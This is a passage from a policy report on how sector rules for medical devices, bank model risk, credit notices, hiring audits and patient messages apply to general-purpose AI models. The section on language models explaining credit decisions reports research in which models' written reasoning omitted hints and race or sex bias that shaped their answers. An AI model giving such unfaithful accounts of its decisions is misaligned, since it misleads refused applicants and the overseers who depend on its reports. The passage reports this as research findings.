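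Certifying such a product reverses the usual order of device risk management. A device maker normally starts with the use, identifies what could hurt a patient, writes requirements that keep the risk acceptable, builds the device to meet them and tests the result. With a general-purpose model, the most important component exists before anyone has written a medical requirement for it. The device maker did not choose the training data and cannot have the model rebuilt, so the maker has to find out what the finished model gets wrong and then add controls, such as a restricted set of sources, a block on certain questions or links that let a doctor check each answer.

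Device makers have long used components they did not design, such as commercial operating systems, and the rules allow this. But an operating system has a specification, and its failures tend to be visible, as when a screen freezes. A language model supplies the medical content itself, and its mistakes can look just like its correct answers. The maker also needs to estimate how often each mistake will occur, which depends on what users will ask.

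Lenz identifies the same gap in the FDA's paper. A test's pass marks should come from the requirements a maker sets at the start of design, but the agency does not discuss how to write those requirements for generative AI. She says this question should arguably come before risk charts and benchmarks.

One way to reduce the problem is to keep the model away from the medical decision. Innolitics describes UpDoc's product, which the FDA cleared through the 510(k) process in December 2025, as a conversational interface around a fixed protocol. UpDoc can write requirements for the protocol in the traditional order and test them one by one. MedTech Dive reported that no device on the market used generative AI in a regulated way, and the two accounts may differ over whether a product like this counts. UpDoc's design would not work for the hospital group's referral letters, because a letter's urgency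 depends on what a family doctor wrote in free text, and the group wants the model to interpret that text.

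## Banking: the user of a model must validate it

ONC and the FDA impose most of their requirements on software suppliers, while US bank supervisors focus first on the user. They expect a bank to test the models it relies on, including those it bought, and to keep testing them while they are in use. A bank using a vendor's model is in much the same position as any deployer of a frontier model, so bank practice is the closest precedent for deploying one.

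The OCC and the Federal Reserve, the US central bank, set out this approach in April 2011 in their *Supervisory Guidance on Model Risk Management*, which bankers know by its reference number, SR 11-7. The Federal Deposit Insurance Corporation (FDIC), which insures deposits and supervises many smaller banks, adopted the guidance in 2017. On 17 April 2026 the three agencies replaced it with a shorter text of the same title, the Federal Reserve's SR 26-2.

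Model risk is the danger that a bank makes a bad decision because a model is wrong or misused. A model that accurately predicts home loan defaults may give wrong predictions if a bank applies it to small businesses.

### What changed between 2011 and 2026

The 2011 guidance defined a model as a quantitative method that uses statistical, economic, financial or mathematical theories to turn input data "into quantitative estimates". The inputs could be expert judgements, "provided that the output is quantitative in nature". The 2026 definition covers only "complex" methods and leaves out simple spreadsheet arithmetic and most software that follows fixed rules.

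| Topic | 2011 | 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Banks | All banks under the two agencies, with simpler steps for small ones | Mainly banks with more than $30 billion in assets |
| Generative AI | Not mentioned | Excluded |
| Who validates | Generally people who neither built nor use the model and have no stake in the result | Experts with "sufficient independence"; the rigour of the review matters more than the organisation chart |
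| Review of each model | At least once a year | As often as the model and its use warrant |
| Board of directors | Approves the policy, directly or through delegates, and gets regular reports on significant model risk | Not mentioned |
| Vendor's model | The bank should require evidence of how the vendor designed and tested it | The bank should develop an understanding of it |
| Bank that ignores the guidance | Examiners could criticise it | No criticism for non-compliance |

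In a footnote to the 2026 text, supervisors reserve the right to respond to violations of law and to "unsafe or unsound practices" that result from poor management of model risk. The FDIC's *Agencies Revise the Interagency Model Risk Management Guidance* (2026) adds that non-compliance "alone" will not bring criticism. A bank that loses heavily on an untested model could still face supervisory action, but an examiner can no longer object merely because the bank departed from the guidance.

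The agencies excluded generative AI and agentic AI, which carries out tasks in several steps, because they considered both "novel and rapidly evolving". They left each bank to determine the controls for such tools through its own risk management practices. American Banker's *Regulators' guidance on model risk leaves many questions unanswered* objected that bankers would have to sort out many concerns about AI themselves.

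The exclusion depends on the technology, not on how the bank uses it. The guidance applies when a large bank estimates a borrower's chance of default with a conventional statistical model, but not when it uses a language model to make the same estimate.

### A language model that drafts credit memos

A credit memo describes a business borrower's finances and the risks of lending to it. The bank's credit committee reads the memo before deciding on the loan. Suppose a bank rents a general-purpose model through an API to draft these memos. The bank's staff wrote the prompt, and a loan officer edits each draft.

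The tool was probably not a model under the 2011 definition, because it produces text. The bank would have had more reason to call it a model if it also proposed a risk rating from 1 to 10. The Federal Reserve and OCC added that qualitative approaches outside the definition should also face "a rigorous control process", so the bank was expected to control the tool either way.

In 2025, researchers applied the guidance to language models anyway. *Model Risk Management for Generative AI In Financial Institutions* (2025) listed what a reviewer should examine at each of the 2011 validation steps. *Generative AI in Financial Institution* (2025) advised banks to treat language models as high-risk by default and include them in their existing model risk programmes. Since April 2026, language models have clearly been outside the guidance, so a bank that puts one through the model risk cycle does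 so by choice or because of its own policy.

### What to write in the inventory

The cycle starts with a list of every model in the bank, kept by one person or team. Under the 2011 guidance, each entry should give the model's purpose, any restrictions on its use, its inputs and outputs, the people responsible, and the dates of past and planned validation.

A bank that uses a general-purpose model has to decide what counts as one entry in its model inventory. If it lists only the model, one entry will cover dozens of unrelated uses, and validators will have no purpose to test against. If it lists each prompt, the inventory will grow with every small edit. Under the 2011 guidance, any variation that "warrants a separate validation" gets its own entry, with cross-references to the others. Drafting credit memos needs different tests from answering customers' emails, so each use should have an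 entry that records which versions of the model and prompt it depends on.

An entry for the memo tool might look like this (the details are invented):

| Field | Entry |
|---|---|
| Purpose | Draft the financial and risk sections of memos for business loans up to $5 million |
| Restrictions | No risk ratings; no loans to borrowers already behind on payments |
| Components | A fixed version of the general-purpose model; prompt version 7; software that calculates financial ratios |
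| Inputs and output | Three years of accounts and the loan application; draft text with page references |
| Owner | Head of business lending |
| Validation | Completed March 2026; repeat after any material change, and by March 2027 at the latest |
| Same model also used in | Customer email assistant; contract search |

When the developer retires that version of the model, the bank can use the bottom row to find every other tool it must retest. The table doesn't cover a loan officer who asks a general chatbot to summarise a borrower's accounts. The bank would have to forbid this use or give it its own entry with a very loosely defined purpose.

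### How much checking the tool deserves

Banks rate their models so they can spend most of their effort on the important ones. Under the 2026 guidance, a model's importance depends on its purpose and its exposure, such as the size of the loan portfolio it affects. If a bank considers a model immaterial, the bank may do little more than list the model, monitor its performance and watch for changes that could make it material.

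The memo tool can affect lending decisions even though it makes none itself and at least two people look at its work before the bank lends any money. A committee member who reads the memo may never open the accounts. If the draft omits a large lawsuit against the borrower and the loan officer misses the omission, the committee will decide without knowing about the lawsuit. The tool's importance therefore depends on how much the committee relies on the memo and how large the loans are.

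Treating every language model as high-risk, as the 2025 survey recommended, would avoid this mistake, but a bank would then have to scrutinize a tool that tidies up meeting notes as closely as one that shapes lending decisions. Its validators would have less time for the lending tool.

### Conceptual soundness without a theory

Validation under the 2011 guidance has three elements: conceptual soundness, ongoing monitoring and outcomes analysis. To review conceptual soundness, validators check whether the model's design makes sense. For a credit score, they examine why the builders chose each variable, whether the borrowers in the data resemble the bank's own and whether another method would work better.

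They cannot do this for a frontier model. No accepted theory explains why a model given a particular set of accounts writes a particular paragraph, and the bank has neither the training data nor the model's internal parameters. The 2026 text is more flexible, although it excludes language models. In it, the Federal Reserve accepts that for some models, interpretability measures or comparison with other models may be more practical than assessing their theory.

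The bank can still review the parts it designed. *Model Risk Management for Generative AI In Financial Institutions* includes the prompt and any tuning of the model among these parts. For the memo tool, validators could check whether the model receives the full accounts or only extracts, whether ordinary software does the arithmetic, and whether each figure in the draft links to a page the loan officer can open. They would be judging the soundness of the whole tool, though they cannot explain how one component, the language model, works.

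Validators can also change the inputs and see how the output changes, which the 2011 guidance calls sensitivity analysis. Suppose a borrower earns $1.2 million a year in cash and owes $1 million in annual loan payments. If validators lower the cash figure to $900,000, the borrower can no longer cover its payments, and the shortfall should appear prominently in the draft. If they only reorder the documents, the assessment should stay the same.

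### Outcomes and overrides

Outcomes analysis compares a model's output with what happened. If a credit model gives each of 1,000 loans a 2% chance of default, the bank should expect about 20 defaults. If 45 borrowers default, chance is an unlikely explanation and the bank should investigate.

A credit memo makes no such prediction, and whether the borrower repays does not show whether the memo was good. The 2025 paper includes false statements and unsuitable language among the problems that outcomes analysis should look for. This stretches the term's original meaning, because the reviewer compares the text with source documents instead of a later event, but it is still a sensible test. Reviewers can check every figure in a sample of drafts against the accounts. Finding omissions will take longer, because someone has to read the whole file and decide what an experienced analyst would have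 included.

Ongoing monitoring continues these tests while the tool is in use. It also covers overrides, when a person ignores or changes the model's output. The Federal Reserve and OCC told banks in 2011 to record the reasons for overrides and track whether the overrides improved results, because frequent overrides often mean that a model needs work.

For the memo tool, the loan officers' edits are the overrides, and software can collect them automatically. If officers keep rewriting the section on a borrower's competitors, the prompt or the sources probably need attention. A low rate of edits is harder to interpret, because the drafts may be good or the officers may have stopped reading them closely. The 2011 guidance also warned that users are less likely to challenge a result that benefits them. A loan officer whose bonus depends on new lending has little reason to correct a draft that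 makes a weak borrower look strong, so someone outside the lending department should also review a sample of the drafts.

Banks were also supposed to test an adjusted model alongside the original before replacing it. For the memo tool, the bank would run the old and new versions of the model on the same loan files. Like a device maker, it therefore needs notice before the model developer withdraws the old version.

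### Limits on use and reports to the board

Under the 2011 guidance, staff who control model risk should have the authority to restrict a model. If validation finds serious problems, the bank should stop using the model or allow it only under tight limits until the problems are fixed. For example, if the bank found that the memo tool handles ordinary companies well but misreads the accounts of groups with many subsidiaries, it could exclude those groups and keep using the tool for other borrowers.

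The guidance calls this kind of scrutiny "effective challenge" and says it requires incentives, competence and influence. A validator who understands language models still lacks influence if the head of lending can overrule them. The 2011 text therefore gave the board ultimate responsibility and required senior managers to report to it on significant risks, both from individual models and from all models combined.

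The combined risk deserves particular attention with general-purpose models. A bank might have 40 tools from a dozen vendors that all send their text to the same model. Even if each tool passed its own validation, one bad update to that model could disrupt lending, customer service and fraud checks on the same morning. Both versions of the guidance ask banks to consider common dependencies like this one, though the agencies had shared data and assumptions in mind.

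### Validating a model the bank cannot see into

Banks bought models from outside companies long before language models, and the vendors often kept their methods secret. The 2011 guidance did not excuse a bank on those grounds. It told banks to do the following:

- get evidence from the vendor on the model's design, testing, limitations and intended use
- find out what data the vendor used and whether they represent the bank's own situation
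- document and justify any customisation
- test the model against the bank's own outcomes, relying more on sensitivity analysis and benchmarking where the code is secret
- plan for the day when the vendor withdraws the model or goes out of business.

A bank validating a frontier model would struggle most with the data, as device makers do. Documents on intended use will also be too broad to show that the model suits credit memos. The bank can do the rest of the validation because it wrote or approved the prompt, has years of old loan files to test on, and can compare several developers' models on those files.

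This is a better division of work than ONC's, which left local testing optional. Bank supervisors expected the bank, which had the local data, to run the local test. They also gave vendors a commercial reason to help, because a bank that followed the guidance would hesitate to buy a model without documentation. Orrick's *Agencies Overhaul Model Risk Management Guidance for Banks* (2026) notes that banks and their service providers had relied heavily on the old guidance. The new guidance still recommends validating vendor models, but it no longer tells banks to demand evidence from the vendor and omits contingency plans.

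### Examiners start asking about AI

By June, despite the April exclusion, regulators had begun to ask about AI during routine visits to banks, according to *Bank Regulators Probe Industry Use of AI* (PYMNTS, 2026), which cites Reuters. *State bank examiners get a playbook for inspecting AI* (Pape, 2026) reports that in September an association of state regulators published questions, documents and risk tiers that examiners may use. State agencies supervise about 79% of US banks, many of which are far below the $30 billion threshold.

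The OCC followed on 4 November with a framework for its own examiners. OCC (2026) uses the term "Super Intelligence" for what US law calls artificial intelligence, in line with a recent executive order, and discloses that it was prepared with AI help. The framework applies mainly to generative and agentic systems, which the April guidance left out. Examiners may judge a tool's risk by the consequences of failure, how much authority the bank has given it and how closely people oversee it. The tool's technical sophistication matters less. In the OCC's example, a simple rule-based program that can start payments may be riskier than an advanced model that only helps with internal drafting.

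The memo tool resembles the safer half of that example, but a credit memo influences a loan. Morrison Foerster's *OCC Issues Supervisory Framework for Bank Use of Super Intelligence* (2026) lists other factors that could move the tool into a higher tier, including the effect on customers and whether the bank can reverse a decision.

The law firm's summary also shows that much of the old cycle remains. A bank may record what each tool is for, what it is not for and who may use it, and link that record to a named owner. It may assess each use before deployment and again after a material change. It may monitor average performance and also look for rare failures that could cause serious harm. The OCC suggests that banks adapt the scope, frequency and independence of their checks to systems that give varying answers or that another company keeps updating. Nearly every item uses the word "may",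 and the framework creates no enforceable standards.

No published survey seems to show how many banks validate their language models, or how well. Examination reports are confidential, so the public cannot learn what examiners have found, and the press has had to rely on insiders. *Banking Watchdogs Ramp Up AI Scrutiny as Stability Fears Mount, Sources Say* (Anand, Seers and Wilkes, 2026) cites six people familiar with the matter in reporting that regulators were stepping up efforts to contain AI risks.

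### What a bank has and a hospital lacks

Neither version of the guidance is law, but it had force because examiners could check whether banks followed it. Federal law requires an on-site examination of most banks every 12 to 18 months, and dedicated teams examine the largest banks all year. An examiner can pick a model from the bank's inventory, read its validation report and ask what the bank did about the problems it describes. If the answer is poor, the OCC can issue a "matter requiring attention", a confidential finding that the bank must correct. If the bank does nothing, the OCC can take formal enforcement action.

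This kind of oversight is more informative than a public model card because it is confidential. A bank can show examiners a failed test or a vendor's trade secrets without revealing them to competitors. But outsiders have to trust the examiners, and borrowers get nothing from the process, because model risk guidance protects the bank from its own mistakes. A borrower who is refused a loan depends on separate rules about notice.

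Banks now have less to fear from an examination. Law360's *Feds Urged To Nix Bank Examiner Limits Over AI Cyber Risks* reports that the senior Democrat on the Senate Banking Committee asked regulators to scrap recent policies that make it harder to criticise banks, warning that they could obstruct oversight of AI risks. According to Compliance Alliance's *OCC Acts to Improve Transparency and Consistency to Bank Enforcement*, the OCC's enforcement policy still means the agency may act against a large or complex bank over practices that would not bring the same response at a community bank.

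Hospitals have no equivalent of the bank examiner. Accreditation surveyors visit most US hospitals about every three years, but they have many other things to inspect, from infection control to fire safety, and no federal rule requires them to ask for an algorithm's validation file. A 2005 federal law lets hospitals report safety problems in confidence to patient safety organisations, which give advice but cannot order a hospital to withdraw a tool.

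Hospitals also have fewer trained validators than large banks, which have employed teams of them for years. Many of the hospitals surveyed in 2023 had not reported testing their predictive models locally, though a university hospital may have statisticians who can do the work. Incentives differ too, because a bank loses its own money when a credit model fails, while a misjudged referral letter harms the patient first.

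Bank supervisors never expected every bank to complete the full cycle. In October 2025 the OCC said that its guidance did not require community banks to validate their models every year, and six months later the agencies generally excluded banks with $30 billion or less in assets. The 2011 text gave smaller institutions the more practical option of hiring outsiders to validate a model, provided that someone inside the bank could understand and evaluate the results. The hospital group could do the same for its referral tool by paying a university team to test it and asking a senior specialist to act on the report, but a firm with ten employees may have nobody who can understand such a report.

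## Credit, hiring and patient messages: telling the person affected

The Equal Credit Opportunity Act, the federal law against discrimination in lending, entitles a loan applicant to know why a bank turned her down. Newer laws give some information about AI to job applicants in New York City and patients in California. All three laws bind the deployer, meaning the lender, the employer or the health care provider.

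### Reasons for refusing credit

Congress has required lenders to give reasons for adverse credit decisions since 1976. According to the legislative history quoted in Consumer Compliance Outlook's *Advanced Topics in Adverse Action Notices Under the Equal Credit Opportunity Act*, Congress wanted to discourage discrimination by making lenders explain their decisions, and to let applicants know what was holding them back, such as a recent change of job or too much debt.

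*§ 1002.9 Notifications*, part of the Consumer Financial Protection Bureau's (CFPB) Regulation B, gives a lender 30 days from a completed application to tell the applicant its decision. If the lender refuses, it must either state the specific principal reasons or tell her that she can ask for them within 60 days. It can't simply say that she didn't reach a qualifying score or meet its internal standards. But it doesn't have to explain how a factor counted against her, so it can list "length of residence" without adding that hers was too short. Small businesses have similar rights, while larger ones, with revenue above $1 million, must ask for the reasons in writing.

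Regulation B makes no exception for complex models. In a 2022 circular, the CFPB told lenders that they still had to give reasons when they used algorithms they did not fully understand. A 2023 circular, printed in the Federal Register as CFPB (2024), covered lenders that tick reasons on the bureau's sample form. If an algorithm refused someone because of her profession, the CFPB thought that giving "insufficient projected income" as the reason would probably be unlawful. It also considered "purchasing history" too vague when a lender had cut a customer's credit limit because of where he shopped.

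The CFPB withdrew both circulars on 12 May 2025, according to its *Withdrawn Guidance*. The duty survives because the circulars only explained existing law. Regulation B still requires specific reasons, and its official commentary requires them to describe "the factors actually considered or scored". Under its appendix, a lender does not comply by ticking the closest box when none is accurate. Lenders have lost the bureau's examples for AI and a signal that it intended to enforce the rule when lenders use complex models.

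A later change limits what an applicant can do with the reason she receives. Cooley's *CFPB Finalizes Significant Changes to Regulation B* (2026) lists three amendments that took effect on 21 July 2026. None concerns notices, but one removes the "effects test", under which a neutral-looking criterion could be unlawful if it excluded one group far more than others. Bloomberg Government's *US Fair Lending Enforcement Curbed Under Trump CFPB’s Final Rule* (2026) describes the test as a tool for finding unintended bias. An applicant who learns that her profession counted against her can no longer argue under Regulation B that the criterion is unlawful merely because it mostly excludes women.

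### How a lender finds the reasons in a score

A traditional credit score adds up points for each factor, so the lender can calculate which factors lowered the applicant's score the most. CFPB's *Comment for 1002.9* describes two acceptable methods. One compares the applicant's points on each factor with the average for applicants who only just passed, and the other with the average for all applicants. The table uses invented figures for a lender with a pass mark of 200.

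| Factor | Her points | Average, just passed | Shortfall | Average, all applicants | Shortfall |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Payment history | 60 | 62 | 2 | 75 | 15 |
| Share of credit limit used | 25 | 45 | 20 | 50 | 25 |
| Time in current job | 30 | 40 | 10 | 42 | 12 |
| Age of oldest account | 45 | 35 | None | 40 | None |
| Recent credit applications | 20 | 20 | 0 | 28 | 8 |
| Total | 180 | 202 | | 235 | |

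Both methods rank the share of her credit limit that she has used first. If the lender gives only two reasons, the second is her time in her job under one method and her payment history under the other. Either notice would be lawful. The CFPB does not require a specific number of reasons but thinks more than four are unlikely to help the applicant.

Machine-learning models are harder to explain because their factors interact. Suppose a model predicts a 5% chance of default for a typical applicant. Heavy debt alone raises the figure to 7%, a new job alone to 6%, and the two together to 14%. Debt adds 2 points if the lender counts it first and 8 if it comes after the new job, an average of 5. The new job adds 1 or 7, an average of 4. These averages, called Shapley values, add up to the full 9-point increase, and the lender would list debt first. The commentary doesn't mention Shapley values,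 but it allows other methods that give substantially similar results.

In both examples, the lender gets the reasons from the model's arithmetic. It needs to know the inputs and be able to run the model, but it doesn't need to ask the model anything.

### When a language model explains itself

A lender could instead give a language model an applicant's whole file and ask for a decision with reasons. As with a model's advice to clinicians, the reasons the model gave might not be the ones that produced its decision. This matters more in lending than under the FDA's exemption, because Regulation B requires lenders to disclose the factors actually considered.

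Researchers call an explanation "faithful" if it reflects what produced the answer. In *Reasoning Models Don't Always Say What They Think*, Chen, Benton and colleagues (2025) at the AI company Anthropic tested faithfulness with multiple-choice questions. They asked each question with and without a hint, such as a user's remark that a certain answer was correct. When a hint changed the model's answer, they checked whether its written reasoning mentioned the hint. Anthropic's Claude 3.7 Sonnet mentioned it in 25% of those cases and DeepSeek's R1 in 39%.

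Tests without planted hints have given better results. Arcuschin, Janiak and colleagues (2025), in *Chain-of-Thought Reasoning In The Wild Is Not Always Faithful*, asked models to compare two things and then swapped the order of the question. Some models contradicted themselves and gave a plausible argument each time. This happened in 13% of question pairs with GPT-4o mini but only 0.04% with Claude 3.7 Sonnet in its reasoning mode. However, the test catches only contradictions, so a lender could not use it to detect a model that always marked down applicants from one neighbourhood and always cited their income.

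Hiring is a closer comparison with lending. Karvonen and Marks (2025), in *Robustly Improving LLM Fairness in Realistic Settings via Interpretability*, had language models screen job candidates and varied the signs of race and sex in their applications. When the setting included realistic details such as the company's name and culture, interview rates differed by up to 12%, in favour of Black and female candidates. This did not show in the models' written reasoning. A rejected candidate given that reasoning as an explanation could not have learned from it that race or sex had played a part.

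All three studies used models that their developers have since replaced, so a lender can't assume that the same percentages apply to its own model, but it can run a test. If the model refuses a loan and cites the applicant's short time in the job, the lender can change only that fact, to ten years, and run the file 20 more times. If the model still refuses in 19 of the runs, the stated reason probably wasn't the main one. The result isn't conclusive, because heavy debt and a new job might each be enough for a refusal, so the lender would also have to change both together. Doing this for every refused applicant would be slow but possible.

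A safer design leaves the decision to an ordinary scoring model. The language model could extract the applicant's income and debts from her bank statements, and the scoring model would use them to make a decision and list the reasons. If the language model misread her salary, the notice might list "income" as a reason, which would at least show her where to look for the mistake.

The bank in the earlier example, which drafts credit memos with a language model, is in a better position because its credit committee makes the decision. When people decide, the CFPB requires reasons that relate to the parts of the applicant's record they actually reviewed. People can misreport their reasons too, but committee members can at least say which figures they discussed. If the bank let the model reject weak applications before the committee saw them, the reasons for those rejections would have to come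 from the model's screening.

### New York's rule on hiring tools

New York City's Local Law 144 covers software that helps employers choose whom to hire or promote. The city council passed it in 2021, and the Department of Consumer and Worker Protection began enforcing it on 5 July 2023. An employer may not use a covered tool unless an independent auditor has checked it for bias within the past year. The employer must also publish a summary of the results and tell candidates who live in the city that it uses the tool.

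DCWP's FAQ, *Automated Employment Decision Tools* (2023), explains that the notice must go out at least ten business days before the employer uses the tool and must name the qualifications or characteristics the tool will assess. An employer can put one general notice on its website, so candidates may never receive one personally. Unlike a refused borrower, a rejected candidate has no right under this law to the reasons for her rejection.

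NYU Langone Health, a New York hospital system, objected even to this notice, arguing in a comment published on DCWP's *Automated Employment Decision Tools (Updated)* that a ten-day wait would prolong staff shortages. It had received 368,536 applications for 12,796 posted positions in a year, about 29 for each, and said it needed data analytics to process them. The final rule lets an employer post the notice once on its website, so the wait need not recur with each vacancy.

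### An impact ratio, worked through

The audit's main result is the impact ratio, which compares how often different groups of candidates get through. DCWP's *Notice of Adoption of Final Rule* (2023) defines it as the selection rate of one group divided by the selection rate of the most selected group. In the department's example, a tool screens résumés and selects 412 of 797 white applicants and 170 of 390 Black applicants:

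- white applicants: 412 ÷ 797 = 51.7%
- Black applicants: 170 ÷ 390 = 43.6%
- impact ratio for Black applicants: 43.6 ÷ 51.7 = 0.84

Under the four-fifths rule, a rule of thumb in US employment law, a ratio below 0.8 suggests possible discrimination and warrants a closer look. The tool in the example passes on this comparison.

The auditor must also calculate ratios for combinations of sex and race, and some of these groups are so small that one selection can change the ratio substantially. In the same example, the tool selected seven of 17 Native American women. Their ratio is 0.79, the only one in the example below 0.8, and one more selection would have raised it to 0.90. Because these women make up less than 2% of applicants, the rule lets the auditor leave out their ratio, although the summary must still give their number and selection rate. A reader could work out the missing ratio from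 those figures, but few job seekers would know how.

For tools that score candidates without selecting anyone, the auditor compares the share of each group that scores above the median. This can hide a large difference among the top scorers. If half the men and half the women score above the median, the ratio of the two shares is 1.0, even if the employer interviews only the top 5% of candidates and all of them are men.

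An impact ratio also doesn't show whether the tool picks good employees. A tool that selected candidates at random would tend to score close to 1.0 in a large enough sample.

The calculation suits general-purpose models in one respect, because it needs only the tool's results and the candidates' sex and race. If an employer asks a language model to rank résumés, an auditor can calculate the ratios without knowing anything about the model's training. But the employer is not allowed to guess candidates' race or sex from their names, so it has to collect that information or use test data.

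Updates are more of a problem because DCWP lets employers rely on an audit for a year even if the tool changes. A ratio may therefore describe a model or prompt that the employer replaced months ago. Employers that use the same tool can also pool their data for an audit. That makes sense for a vendor's fixed scoring product, but two employers that send different prompts to the same language model are in effect using different tools.

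### Who decides whether the law applies

Local Law 144 applies only if a tool "substantially" assists or replaces human judgement. DCWP narrowed this to three situations: the employer relies solely on the tool's score, ranking or recommendation, gives that output more weight than any other criterion, or uses it to overrule a conclusion reached in another way.

Suppose two employers use the same model to score résumés. One gives the score 40% of the weight in its decision and gives an interview and a skills test 30% each. The other gives the score 30% and the interview and the test 35% each. Only the first employer needs an audit, provided that neither uses the score to screen people out earlier or to overrule other evidence. Candidates can't see the weights, so they can't tell which employer they are dealing with. Few managers weigh evidence this precisely, so an employer that wants to avoid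 the law can usually describe its process in a way that falls outside it.

*Null Compliance* (2024) shows that the law had little visible effect in its first months. In October and November 2023, 155 students at Cornell University searched for disclosures from 391 employers, spending up to 30 minutes on each employer. The researchers found 18 audit reports and 13 notices, including a few additions from employers. Only 11 employers had published both.

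The other employers did not necessarily break the law. Some may not have used such tools, and others may have sent notices by email, which the students would have missed because they didn't apply for jobs. The sample consisted largely of employers that hire Cornell graduates. Of the 26 employers that answered the researchers' questions, 23 said that the law did not apply to them. The researchers call it "null compliance" when an outsider who finds no audit cannot tell whether the employer needed one. One employer published an audit but argued in a long disclaimer that the law did not cover its tool.

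The published audits looked very good, with only nine of 386 impact ratios below 0.8. The tools may have been fair, but auditors interviewed for a companion study said that many tools on the market, if not most, fell below that level. Several auditors had clients who paid for an audit and then chose not to publish it. One employer had taken down a report with two low ratios before the Cornell search began.

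Employers have a reason to keep bad results private. Local Law 144 sets no minimum impact ratio and, according to DCWP, requires no particular action after an audit. But a low ratio on a public website could help someone bring a discrimination case under other laws. The researchers put the maximum fine for failing to publish at $547,500 a year, and a federal lawsuit can cost much more.

### The comptroller's audit

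The New York State Comptroller examined DCWP's enforcement from July 2023 to June 2025 and judged it "ineffective". According to DLA Piper's *Critical audit of NYC’s AI hiring law signals increased risk for employers* (2026), the department had reviewed 32 companies and identified one case of non-compliance, while the comptroller's staff found at least 17 potential cases among the same companies. DCWP had not used its own enforcement workbook or consulted the city's technology office.

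The department also relied on complaints, which often failed to reach it. When the auditors called the city's 311 hotline about hiring tools, staff misrouted 75% of the calls. DCWP's *Automated Employment Decision Tools (AEDT)* explains that candidates can complain if an employer used a tool without an audit, a published summary or a notice, but candidates who get no notice may not know that a tool was used. DCWP has agreed to most of the comptroller's recommendations, including handling complaints better and, where appropriate, asking employers to demonstrate their tools.

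Better enforcement would not fix the definition, because an inspector would still have to accept that the employer with the 30% weighting needs no audit. *Null Compliance* recommends that the law cover any system that produces a score or ranking from job seekers' data, however the employer claims to use it. This definition would also work better for general-purpose models, because it would cover a manager who pastes two résumés into a chatbot and asks which candidate is stronger. But the employer might not know about the conversation, let alone have enough records for an auditor to calculate a ratio.

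### California's notice on patient messages

California's AB 3030 has applied since January 2025. It covers hospitals, clinics and doctors' practices that use generative AI to write or speak to patients about their health. Each message must include a disclaimer that AI generated it and clear instructions for contacting a human. The disclaimer must appear at the beginning of a letter or email, stay visible throughout an online chat, and be spoken at the start and end of a phone call.

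The law exempts messages about administrative matters such as appointments and bills. It also exempts any message that a licensed or certified health care provider has read and reviewed.

The duty depends on what the message is and who has checked it, not on which model wrote it or what the developer intended the model for. If the hospital group operated in California and used its general-purpose model to answer patients' questions about test results, its IT staff could add the disclaimer and a phone number to the template in an afternoon, without any information from the model developer. Updating the model would not make the notice inaccurate, but the group would still need a reliable record of which messages a clinician had reviewed.

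AB 3030's exemption for reviewed messages is sensible if the review is careful, because the patient then gets a clinician's judgement. It also gives hospitals a reason to have someone read the drafts. But the law sets no standard for how thorough a review must be, and clinicians can miss errors in fluent text. In *Opportunities and risks of artificial intelligence in patient portal messaging in primary care*, Biro, Handley and colleagues (2025) asked 20 primary care doctors to answer simulated patient messages with the help of AI drafts. Four of the drafts contained errors. Depending on the draft, 35% to 45% of the doctors sent it unedited, and only one doctor addressed all four errors.

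The study was small and the patients were not real, but it shows a weakness in the rule. The rule requires no notice when a doctor approves a wrong answer after a quick glance, but does require one on a correct answer that no doctor reviewed. Extending the notice to every AI draft would fix this, though patients who saw the same line on every message might soon stop reading it.

The notice doesn't cover accuracy either, so a patient who receives AI-written advice about a new medicine learns that she may want to check it, but not how often such advice is wrong. If someone answers the phone, the number is probably the more useful part of the notice.

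### What people can do with the information

The table compares the three laws from the recipient's side.

| | Credit notice | New York hiring law | California patient notice |
|---|---|---|---|
| When the person hears | After a refusal | Before the employer uses the tool | With the message |
| What the person learns | The main reasons for her own refusal | That the employer uses a tool and what it assesses; published results for groups | That AI wrote the message and how to reach a human |
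| What the deployer needs | A reliable way to identify the factors behind each decision | Selection results by sex and race, and an independent auditor | A record of which messages a clinician reviewed |
| What the person can do | Correct an error, improve her finances, try another lender or challenge discrimination | Decide not to apply, request an accommodation or complain | Contact a human before acting on the message |

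The credit notice is the most useful to its recipient and the hardest to produce with a language model. If it lists missed payments as the reason for refusal and the applicant never missed any, she can ask the credit bureau to correct its records and then apply again. But the lender can only state the reason if it knows why it refused her, and the model developer can't tell the lender because the developer has never seen her file.

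A New York job seeker has fewer options. DCWP's rule requires an employer to explain how to request another selection process or a reasonable accommodation only "if available", and no employer has to offer an alternative process. DLA Piper describes such requests as a right to "opt out" of the tool. Someone with a disability may have a right to an accommodation under other laws, but for most other candidates, opting out can mean not applying for the job.

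The published ratios don't help much with that choice. The Cornell students found the reports hard to locate, and none of the 13 distinct reports explained the results well enough to guide an applicant. Even a clear report wouldn't let applicants compare the algorithm with human recruiters, because employers don't have to publish the same figures for them. A Black applicant who sees a ratio of 0.84 can't tell whether a person reading her résumé would treat her better or worse. Regulators, journalists and lawyers could make more use of the ratios, especially if employers had to file them in one public database, as *Null Compliance* suggests.

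None of these laws would help a patient if the hospital group's model underrated the urgency of her referral letter. She would receive a letter with an appointment six months away. Even in California, that letter would not have to mention that a model had proposed the delay, because AB 3030 does not require disclosure in messages about scheduling.

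## What rules for general-purpose models already give deployers

The duties described so far depend on what an organisation does with an algorithm, such as lending money or treating patients. Since 2025, the EU and several US states have also regulated the companies that train general-purpose models, whatever their customers use the models for. If these laws already gave a hospital or bank the information it needed, there would be less reason to adapt the older sector rules.

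### What EU law requires of model developers

The European Commission's *Article 53*, part of its online edition of the AI Act, lists four duties for a company that puts a general-purpose model on the EU market. The developer must:

- keep technical documentation, including the results of its evaluations, and give it to the EU's AI Office or national authorities on request
- give information to companies that want to build the model into their own AI systems
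- have a policy for complying with copyright law
- publish a summary of the content it used to train the model.

The first two duties do not apply to open-source models whose weights and architecture are public, unless a model is advanced enough to pose what the Act calls "systemic risks".

The duties began in August 2025, but developers of models released before that month have until August 2027 to comply. The AI Office could not enforce the duties until 2 August 2026. Stan (2026) reports in *The EU can now inspect AI models, block market access* that the Commission can evaluate models, restrict access to them and impose fines of up to 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million.

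The second duty matters most to organisations that use AI. The European Commission's *Annex XII* lists the 11 items that integrators must receive at a minimum. They include the tasks the model is meant for, the acceptable use policy, the number of parameters, the formats of inputs and outputs, the licence, and the type and origin of the training data. None of the items is a measure of how well the model performs a task. Article 53 also requires the documentation to give integrators "a good understanding of the capabilities and limitations" of the model, but it protects the developer's trade secrets.

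If the hospital group were in the EU, it would probably be entitled to this information because it built the referral tool itself, whereas a hospital that bought a finished tool would not be.

### Who can see each item

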